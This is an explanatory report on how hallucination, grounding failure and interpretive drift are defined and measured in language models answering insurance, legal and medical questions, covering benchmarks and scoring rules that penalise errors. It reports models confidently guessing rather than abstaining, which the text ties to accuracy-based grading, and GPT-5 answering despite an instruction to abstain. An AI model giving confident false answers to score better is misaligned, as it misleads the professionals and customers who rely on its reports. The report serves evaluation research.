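# How hallucination and grounding failures are measured in language models answering professional questions

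## What counts as a hallucination, a grounding failure or a drift in interpretation

Lawyers, doctors, bankers and insurance staff now use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude at work. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text. They answer questions in fluent prose whether or not the content is right. A hallucination, in the broadest sense, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A grounding failure is a statement that the source supplied to the model, or cited by it, does not support, even if the statement is true. Interpretive drift is a change in how a model interprets a text when neither the text nor the facts have changed.

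Researchers distinguish these failures in different ways, partly because the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, researchers also began using it for factual errors.

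### One policy, five faulty answers

Suppose a warehouse owner has a property policy that covers storm damage (clause 3) and excludes flood damage (clause 8). Clause 11 narrows clause 3 by covering damage from water that comes in through the roof only if a roofer inspected the roof in the past twelve months. The policy doesn't define "storm". On a night of heavy rain and moderate wind, water comes through the roof and ruins the stock. A claims handler gives a model the whole policy and asks whether it covers the damage. The model's answer could go wrong in the following five ways.

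- An invented endorsement: the model answers that endorsement 14 extends the cover to all water damage. An endorsement is an amendment attached to a policy, and this policy has no endorsement 14.
- A miscited clause: the model answers that under clause 3 the insurer pays for water damage whatever the cause. Clause 3 exists, but it covers storm damage only.
- An outside fact: the model adds that the US government runs a National Flood Insurance Program. This is true, and nothing in the policy mentions it.
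- A shifting storm: on Monday the model takes "storm" to include heavy rain and answers that the policy covers the loss. On Tuesday, with the same policy and the same question, it takes "storm" to require violent wind and answers that the policy does not.
- A missing condition: the model answers that clause 3 covers storm damage and clause 8 excludes flood damage. Both statements are correct. It leaves out clause 11, and the owner has no inspection report.

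### Truth about the world, or faithfulness to the document

Some definitions count a statement as a hallucination if it is factually wrong. The invented endorsement and the miscited clause both qualify because they misstate what the policy contains, but the outside fact does not, because the federal program exists. Other definitions count any statement that the document given to the model does not support, so the outside fact is also a hallucination. RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages, uses this kind of definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) states that a factually correct statement may still count as hallucinated if the supplied context does not support it.

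A sentence can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which contradicts the passage but is true of the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), includes a milder case in which a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* gives the right author but adds a completion date that the reference text does not contain. The survey follows a common convention in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something the source cannot confirm.

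An insurer has good reason to prefer the document test, even though it penalizes harmless additions. A model that adds a harmless remark about federal flood insurance to one answer may add a different insurer's definition of flood to another, and a claims handler reading the answer can't distinguish either addition from the policy wording.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring method. It defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input it received, and treats correctness about the world separately, as factuality. It also redefines "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data. In one example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest summer Olympics. By late 2024 that was wrong, but it isn't a hallucination under this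 definition because it agrees with the training data. In another, a model receives a document placing the 2024 Games in Cape Town and answers Paris. That answer is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, that a model may have learned a fact elsewhere, so disagreement with a Wikipedia article is weak evidence of hallucination. They keep the idea of groundedness, which counts an output as a hallucination if neither the model's learned knowledge nor the documents in its context support it, but they test for it differently. The model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judging program then looks for the source (reference grounding)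 and reads it to see whether it contains what the model attributes to it (content grounding). A claim that fails either check is a hallucination. The invented endorsement fails the reference check, and the miscited clause fails the content check. Content failures are easy to miss without opening the source, and Fan and colleagues found that they persist even in models with web search.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, define a hallucination as any statement, made without qualifying language, that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. A claim is unverified if it comes with no source, or with a source too weak to settle it. The definition covers the outside fact if the model gives no source, and each reading of "storm" if the model states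 it without qualification and an expert cannot confirm it. A model that hedges every sentence would produce few hallucinations by this definition, but also few useful answers.

Applied to the warehouse policy, the definitions sort the five answers roughly as follows.

| Faulty answer | False about the world | Unsupported by the policy | Ungrounded (Bang and colleagues; Fan and colleagues) | Expert-judged (Norman and colleagues) |
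|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented endorsement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miscited clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside fact | No | Yes | Not if training data or a sound citation supports it, unless the task confines the model to the policy | Yes, if stated flatly without an adequate source |
| Shifting storm | Only if one reading is demonstrably wrong | Only if the wording rules one reading out | Only if the wording rules one reading out | Yes, if stated flatly and an expert cannot confirm it |
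| Missing condition | No | No | No | No |

Liu and colleagues argue that most of this disagreement would disappear if researchers stated three things before counting: what reference settles the truth, which part of it the model could see, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. In the warehouse example, these might be the policy in force on the night of the loss, its full text, and a rule that the policy wording overrides general knowledge. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those settings. Researchers still disagree about claims that nobody can check. Liu and colleagues mark them "unknown" and do not automatically treat them as hallucinations, whereas Norman and colleagues count them. The stricter rule seems better for professional answers that a customer will rely on, since a handler cannot defend a decision with a statement no one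 can verify. It will also produce higher rates, so a reader who compares rates measured under the two rules may mistake a difference in definition for a difference between models.

### Errors that some researchers keep apart

A model might read every clause correctly and then subtract the deductible twice. Fan and colleagues would call this faulty reasoning and not count it as a hallucination; their example is a model that answers 3 to 1 + 1. Alansari and Luqman include a very similar error, an answer of 50 to 5 + 5 × 5, in their definition as a logical inconsistency. They also include failures to follow instructions, such as writing a paragraph when the user asked for a sentence. The argument for separating these errors is that a better document will not fix arithmetic, and an average that mixes document and arithmetic problems does not show which needs work.

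Bad retrieval can also produce an answer that is faithful to its source but false. Retrieval means finding passages in a document collection and giving them to the model to answer from. Most professional tools depend on it because users don't paste a whole policy archive into a question. If the search step fetches last year's wording, the model may accurately report a clause that has expired. The answer then misstates the customer's cover, even though it matches the passages the model was given. Fan and colleagues set such cases aside as retrieval errors, which makes sense for a researcher studying the model. But an insurer that has bought the whole system should count them, because the customer receives the same wrong answer either way.

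None of the definitions in the table covers omissions, because they all apply to statements, and a missing condition is not a statement. Measures of completeness do not necessarily help. In one HalluLens task, a long answer gets credit for the number of supported claims it contains, up to a fixed quota, which Agnimo and colleagues set at 32. An answer with 32 true claims about the warehouse policy would get full credit on that measure even if it did not mention the roof inspection. To detect the omission, someone has to list beforehand what a good answer must include. Such a list, usually written by experts, is called a rubric.

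A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only confident errors should be called hallucinations, because an openly uncertain answer warns the reader to check. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. The survey is small, but it suggests that many published rates mix false statements with admissions of ignorance, which have very different consequences at a claims desk.

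Drift is the hardest of these failures to define in terms of truth, because no single answer shows it. A model's answers about the storm on Monday and Tuesday may differ and each still be defensible. *Prudential Reliability of Large Language Models in Reinsurance* (2025), a framework for judging models used in the insurance that insurers buy, lists interpretive drift alongside hallucination. *Beyond Hallucination* describes a related failure in questions about whether an integration course in Brussels is mandatory for a newcomer from outside the European Union. A model can give users different impressions of their obligations in English, French and Dutch without inventing any law.

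Kim and colleagues catch some of these cases by varying the model's settings and rewording the question without adding hints. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, meaning that the model had access to the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. If every version produces a confident error, they call it a confabulation. The test needs a known correct answer, which a question about an undefined word in a policy may not have.

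Courts meet this problem regularly. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a US case about a contractor's liability cover, involved a dispute over the meaning of "landscaping". *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a test scenario based on the case, in which the contractor installs an in-ground trampoline, and treats the ordinary meaning of such a word as varied and partly subjective. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests, includes an insurance task with three possible answers: the policy clearly covers the claim, clearly does not, or is unclear. It treats disagreement among human readers as a sign of ambiguous wording. On that view, both of the model's answers about the storm may be wrong, since each is more definite than the policy allows.

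### The unit, the denominator and the standard of truth

Even with a definition settled, three further choices can change a published rate by a factor of ten or more. One is whether to count individual claims or whole answers. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined eight systems that retrieve legal text and answer from it, using questions about the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code. They divided each answer into claims, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately. For one system, which paired GPT-5 with keyword search, 1.5% of the claims about GDPR were hallucinations, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. The rate per answer was higher because each answer contained nearly 18 claims. If every claim had an independent 1.5% chance of failing, about 24% of answers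 of that length would contain a failure.

Counting whole conversations would raise the figure again, since each further answer brings new chances of error. The right unit depends on who uses the output and how. For a handler who acts on complete answers, the relevant figure is about 20%. The 1.5% figure is useful to a reviewer who has to find the errors, because it shows how thinly they are spread.

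A hallucination rate depends partly on how researchers count claims they cannot verify. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports 85,022 claims made by interacting models, of which 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinations and 2,189 could not be verified. The hallucination rate is 6.5% of all claims, or 6.7% if the unverifiable claims are excluded. Counting the unverifiable claims as failures too, as Norman and colleagues might, raises the rate to 9.1%. Fan and colleagues divide by the claims that their program could extract and verify, so a vague answer with nothing checkable does not affect their rate.

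The way a hallucination rate treats abstentions can change which model looks better. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of models that must remember patients' details, defines the rate as the share of incorrect responses in which the model answered confidently when it should have declined. Suppose two models are each asked 100 answerable questions. The first gets 90 right and 10 confidently wrong, while the second gets 50 right and 20 confidently wrong, and abstains on 30. Their rates are 10% and 20% per question asked, or 10% and about 29% per question attempted. On the MedMemoryBench formula, with abstentions counted as incorrect, the rates are 100% and 40%, so the second model looks much better despite giving twice as many false answers. The formula measures what a model does when it cannot give the right answer, and a reader who takes it for an error rate could choose the less accurate model.

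The remaining question is the standard of truth, meaning what each claim is checked against and who checks it. Das and colleagues report a broad rate, which counts claims the evidence contradicts and claims it neither supports nor contradicts, and a strict rate, which counts only contradicted claims. When GPT-5 used a search method that matches meaning instead of keywords, 36.2% of its answers on GDPR contained a hallucination by the broad standard and 5.3% by the strict one. These strict figures need care. If both rates compare the same claims with the same evidence, the strict rate cannot be higher than the broad one, but on the civil code it sometimes is. For GPT-5 with keyword search, the strict rate was 16.6% and the broad rate 8.3%, and the paper does not explain why.

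Automatic graders, which are language models that score another model's answers, also make mistakes, yet many studies treat their verdicts as correct. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) reviewed by hand all 606 instances in which their grader had flagged a claim as contradicting a European heart-disease guideline. They labelled 284 of these as true hallucinations, and a practising internist confirmed each one. Another 235 were the grader's own errors, 50 came from differences between sources, and 37 came from differences between versions of a guideline. A study that relied on this grader alone would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as the hand review found. The same version problem arises in insurance, where a statement about last year's policy wording may be accurate but wrong for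 this year's loss.

### The case for open, repeatable, expert-grounded benchmarks

People with professional knowledge should help set the standard of truth for a hallucination benchmark. Norman and colleagues argue that a useful benchmark must meet three conditions. First, developers should be able to run it privately and repeatedly while they build a model, so that they do not tune the model to a public leaderboard. Norman and colleagues cite a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all other entrants combined. Second, the questions, code and scores should be open, so that others can verify a seller's claims. Third, experts from the field should take part from the first draft of the questions.

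Their evidence for the last condition is an experiment that went wrong. They put 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis to GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, and collected expert answers to the same questions. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions. The research team wrote the medical ones from public material, and a physician later answered them. An automatic tool then gave every response 12 scores, including the density of factual claims and the number of references. The physician's overall hallucination score was considerably worse than the model's. His answers were dense with claims, and when the researchers pressed him for the source he would cite, he replied "med school". He had cited nothing in his answers because doctors do not cite sources to patients.

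The result shows convincingly that those scores did not measure hallucination. It is weaker evidence that involving experts earlier would have fixed the scores, because the study used one physician and one model and never tested that remedy. A tool that penalises dense and uncited prose might have given the physician low scores no matter who wrote the questions.

Norman and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that benchmarking is misguided because no one can eliminate hallucinations entirely. They reply that not knowing how far hallucinations can be reduced is no reason to stop reducing them, and that fluent text makes users less likely to notice the errors that remain. The second objection is that experts cost several hundred dollars an hour. They reply that this is tiny beside the cost of training a model, and that many teams can reuse the same expert work across generations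 of models. The third is that the market will supply good tests. They expect it to supply too few, because a company that pays for an open benchmark also helps its competitors.

The reply on cost is the weakest of these. It describes expertise as "evergreen", needing replacement only when the underlying science, law or art changes, but in medicine and insurance that happens often. Masimov and colleagues chose heart guidelines for their study partly because new versions appear every few years, and an insurer may reword its policies even more often.

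Publishing test questions also creates a problem that these three objections do not cover. The questions can end up in the training data of the next model, which then scores well without being more reliable. Bang and colleagues found this in TruthfulQA, a widely used public test. Insurers now share the worry. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* covers a report that lists training on benchmark material among the gaps in current evaluation. HalluLens avoids the problem by generating new questions for each evaluation. A policy-wording benchmark could do the same, but an expert would have to check every new batch, which strengthens the objection about cost.

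## Short-answer tests and the penalty for guessing

A benchmark can mislead through its scoring as well as through leaked questions. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a model that guesses when it is unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one of two main reasons models hallucinate. The other is statistical and applies even before a model is tested. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Georgia Tech announced in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* that Nature has since accepted a version of the paper.

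### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to reproduce the patterns of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if that text contained none, because some facts follow no pattern. A model that has seen enough English can spell a word it has rarely met, but a thousand known birthdays don't help it predict the next person's. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

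The expected number of errors of this kind depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Turing's method takes that 20% as an estimate of the chance that the next birthday from the same source belongs to someone the text has not covered. For that person, the model has learned that the answer should be a date but has no information about which one, so it will be right about once in 365 tries. A model that has only been pretrained should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

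The proof compares generating a true answer with the easier task of recognising one. Any model can be used to sort a set of answers, half of them true and half plausible errors picked at random, by labelling an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice its error rate in this sorting task, less some small corrections. No model can reliably tell the true birthday of a person the training data never mentions from the 364 false ones, so it must also make errors when it generates answers.

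For facts without a pattern, the result (which holds with a probability of at least 99%) is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, and N is the number of training examples. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's own answers that pass the 1/E threshold and the share of training answers that do. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The term in N matters more than the 20% rule of thumb suggests. With a million examples it subtracts nearly 12 percentage points, so even for a perfectly calibrated model with s at 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. With 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18%.

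Many of an insurance handler's questions resemble the birthday case. A clause that one insurer uses in one policy may appear in the training text once or not at all, and a model can't work out its deductible from the rules of English. Other errors don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues class V3's failure as a weakness of the model, since the information it needed was in the question.

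### Making a wrong answer cost something

After pretraining, developers adjust the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30, while the other guesses with a one-in-five chance each time and gets 6 more right and 24 wrong. Accuracy counts wrong answers the same as abstentions, so the second model scores higher, 76 to 70. Under this rule, abstaining never scores better than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

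Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The model reads that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) and rearranging gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so answering is better only when the model's confidence p is above the threshold t.

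At t = 0.5, an error loses 0.5/0.5, or 1 point. At t = 0.75 it loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives the middle penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) The expected score for one answer depends on the model's confidence as follows.

| Chance of being right | Error costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Error costs 3 (t = 0.75) | Error costs 9 (t = 0.9) |
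|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Exam boards have used penalties like this for decades, including in India's engineering entrance exams and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Hallucination researchers had already tried them too. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to print the threshold in the instructions. Otherwise, a model that answers rarely and one that answers often will each be best under a different hidden penalty, and nobody can say which is better. With a stated threshold, one model can be best at every setting, and a tester can check whether it answers less often as t rises. The second is to include the penalty in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because a special hallucination test has little influence if every other score rewards guessing.

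### How well the theory holds up

Some researchers have argued that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects this because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate. It has a calculator and a fixed list of questions with answers, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. This refutes the strict claim, but the program would answer too few questions to be useful. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical results in which a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or lose part of the range of valid responses. A developer can therefore reduce errors by giving up some of that range, and has to decide how much.

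Better models with search seem unlikely to make the problem disappear. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing, a test graded on accuracy still rewards guessing. Both arguments seem right, but they don't establish how common errors will be.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that grading on accuracy causes today's models to guess. The mathematics shows only that guessing is the best strategy for a model graded this way, and developers also train on human preferences and unpublished tests. The preprint reprints a chart in which GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after later training. That fits the theory, but many things change during later training. The preprint does not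 include a direct test, which would train the same model twice, with and without a penalty for errors.

Kalai and colleagues concede that their three outcomes are crude. A wrong date and a wrong drug dose receive the same penalty under the rule, and hedged or partial answers earn no credit. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and its users. An insurer choosing a model for one job can better estimate that harm.

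### AA-Omniscience

Among tests covering professional subjects, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this proposal. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures and ranks AI models, produced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined group for science, engineering and mathematics. The test is closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search.

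A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. It then revised or discarded any that had more than one answer or tested knowledge of the source instead of the subject. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had too many answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council decision of 2020. It discarded a question about when someone last modified a page of software documentation. Jackson and colleagues also tested candidate questions on models from many leading laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough.

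That filter affects how to read every result, because the questions were chosen partly for their difficulty and are meant to be answerable only by an expert. A model that gets 12% of them wrong could have a much lower error rate on a claims department's routine questions, or a higher one on wording it has never seen. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions are all in English and rely heavily on sources from English-speaking countries, and that having GPT-5 write them may favour models of the same family.

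Each model is instructed to give just the answer, and to say clearly if it doesn't know or needs more context. The instruction includes the words "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This invites the model to abstain but, unlike Kalai and colleagues' rule, specifies no penalty or threshold.

An automatic grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, compares each answer with a reference answer and assigns one of four labels. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human grading more closely than three alternatives did. The choice of grader can affect scores, which rose slightly when Artificial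 Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its wider set of tests in August.

Three figures come out of the four counts. With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. An error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds, so the index follows the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t set at 0.5. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, as does the MedMemoryBench formula.

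At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) described the best models as right only slightly more often than wrong. In the table below, the share of wrong answers and the approximate values in the other columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model (November 2025) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index |
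|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, but ranked below it. GPT-5 had the same instruction to abstain but usually answered anyway. The ranking also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so an insurer choosing a model by the overall index might not have picked the best one for medical claims.

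A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, but every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues nonetheless suggest that a later version might cut the penalty to half a point. That would be the wrong change for professional use because, by the formula of Kalai and colleagues, it would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 33%.

Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro reached an index of 13 soon after the launch. In a later Artificial Analysis ranking on the original questions, GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. In October 2026 the company launched version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy to separate the models. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, 3,000 questions remain.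 Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so comparing scores across versions doesn't show whether models have improved or got worse.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, at its highest setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Leaked questions do not seem to explain the scores, since across 86 models the average score was 0.2 points lower on the questions the company publishes than on those it keeps private. This small gap is weaker evidence against leakage than it looks, because Jackson and colleagues chose the original public questions so that scores on them would match those on the full set.

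### One model, three very different numbers

Claude Fable 5.2's results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Its net score is its accuracy minus its share of wrong answers, so if it answers 79% of questions correctly and its net score is 67, it answers about 12% wrongly. The other 9% are abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, which is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

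Both figures are correct, so a seller and a critic could each quote the one that suits them. A handler who wants to know how often this model will answer questions of this kind falsely needs the 12%. The 57% measures how often the model guesses wrong, rather than holding back, when it lacks the right answer. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

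A penalty for errors combines correct answers and errors in one score. If each error deducts 9 points, Fable scores 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, which is worse than the 0 it would get by refusing every question. A Gemini 4 model with a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy of A percent answers 0.04 × (100 − A) percent of the questions wrongly, so it scores A − 0.36 × (100 − A), or 1.36A − 36. Artificial Analysis' published summary of the leaders does not give A, but any accuracy above about 5% would put Gemini's score above −29. Even if rounding in all the published figures worked against Gemini, an accuracy of about 14% would be enough, so the penalty almost certainly reverses the order of the two models.

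The table shows this calculation for three possible accuracies. Gemini's true accuracy cannot be much above 65%, or its net score would have put it among the top three.

| Model | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (79% right, 12% wrong) | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4, if 60% right | 58 | 55 | 46 |
| Gemini 4, if 40% right | 38 | 33 | 18 |
| Gemini 4, if 20% right | 17 | 10 | −9 |
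| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This fairly compares how the two models behaved, but perhaps not what they are capable of, because neither had been told that the penalty for an error was 9 points. Fable might have abstained far more often if it had known, and Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the threshold in the question for this reason.

Artificial Analysis has done much of what they asked for by including the test in its main ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the ranking score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With these weights, a model at the top of the table can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose Fable turned one abstention in every hundred questions into a correct answer. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to its score. But its 12 errors would now be out of 20 questions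 not answered correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which subtracts 0.14 points. Its score would fall by about 0.04 points even though it made no new errors. The effect is tiny, and the net score doesn't have this flaw.

### Invented terms and false premises

The questions in AA-Omniscience are about real things, but a handler may also ask about something that does not exist, such as endorsement 14 in the warehouse policy. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests how models respond to such questions, using 62,411 invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real ones from medicine, science, law and lists of events to make terms such as "hemophilia lymphoma", "reversion nullius" and the "Delta Air train crash". They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Since there is nothing to know about such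 a term, they count any reply that does not abstain as a hallucination.

The form of the question made a large difference to the hallucination rate. Across six small open models, 16.2% of replies to questions about whether something existed were hallucinations, compared with 33.4% of replies to questions about what it meant. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study. On a subset of about a thousand invented terms, it failed on 6% of the questions about existence and 42% of those about meaning. For a claims desk, "Is there an endorsement 14?" is therefore a safer question than "What does endorsement 14 cover?"

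Larger models and models with specialist training did not reliably hallucinate less. On questions about meaning, the larger of two Llama 3 models hallucinated on 51% of the invented terms and the smaller on 26%. SaulLM, a model that its developers adapted for law, averaged a 90% hallucination rate on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was based on. In medicine, one specialised model hallucinated much less than its general counterpart (47% compared with 90%), and another hallucinated somewhat more. These specialised models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the legal and medical products on sale now. But they show that training on a profession's texts can make a model more fluent in its vocabulary without making it better at recognising invented terms.

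A model may have a low rate simply because it abstains a lot. Jung and Gonen checked this by also asking about common real terms, and found that three of the models that did best on invented terms abstained more on real ones too. They argue that the test has wider value because abstention on invented terms tracked abstention on rare real terms fairly closely across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject (a correlation of 0.78, against 0.31 for common terms). This is useful because the singleton argument predicts trouble with rare terms, and it is hard to write enough questions about them by hand.

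In a hand check of 64 abstentions, 17% still contained a false or invented statement about something related. For example, when asked about the Delta Air train crash, Qwen 3 first replied that no such event seemed to be on record, then invented an incident involving a derailment near Atlanta's airport.

Jung and Gonen's definition of hallucination is too strict for some terms. "Levamisole dermatitis" has no match in the document collection, but levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor would readily take the phrase to mean a skin reaction to it. A model that gave this explanation would count as hallucinating. Jung and Gonen repeated the analysis without the terms that a web search flagged as real (4.6% of those checked), and the findings held, but this does not address new phrases that still make sense.

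A false premise is harder to notice when it concerns something real. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 questions on health, finance and law, each opening with "As we know" and a confidently stated falsehood. In one, the false premise is that city governments are immune from all liability for injuries on neglected roads, and the question is when someone can sue a public works department. An automatic grader judged whether someone reading the reply would realise that the premise was false, and it agreed with human reviewers on 90–95% of a sample.

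GPT-5 passed on 90% of the questions on average, and the five open models on 69% to 78%. But many replies were empty, repeated the question or contained stray formatting, and the researchers counted these as failures. When they removed every question to which any model had given such a reply, Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 73% to 95%, overtaking GPT-5, which scored 91%. The percentages imply that only about 225 of the 400 questions remained. The revised ranking is more useful for studying whether models recognise falsehoods, but a firm that would have to run the model needs the original one, because empty replies are no use to customers. The firm may be able to fix the formatting faults itself.

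The pass mark also doesn't distinguish hallucinations from omissions. All six models failed a question that falsely called the cash-to-revenue ratio a common measure of solvency and then asked what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. A model that answers this question correctly without mentioning the false premise has omitted something but hasn't hallucinated. When Szelestey and colleagues checked the individual facts in longer replies from one model, Qwen3-30B, they found almost the same number of correct facts with a false premise (7.70 per reply) as without one (7.65). In health, though, the number fell from 9.28 without a false premise to 8.48 with one.

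A correct answer can still do harm if it leaves a false premise uncorrected. For example, a claims handler might wrongly state that clause 3 covers all water damage and ask how soon the owner must report a loss. If the model gives only the correct deadline, the handler will still believe that the clause covers all water damage.

### Systems that search or read documents

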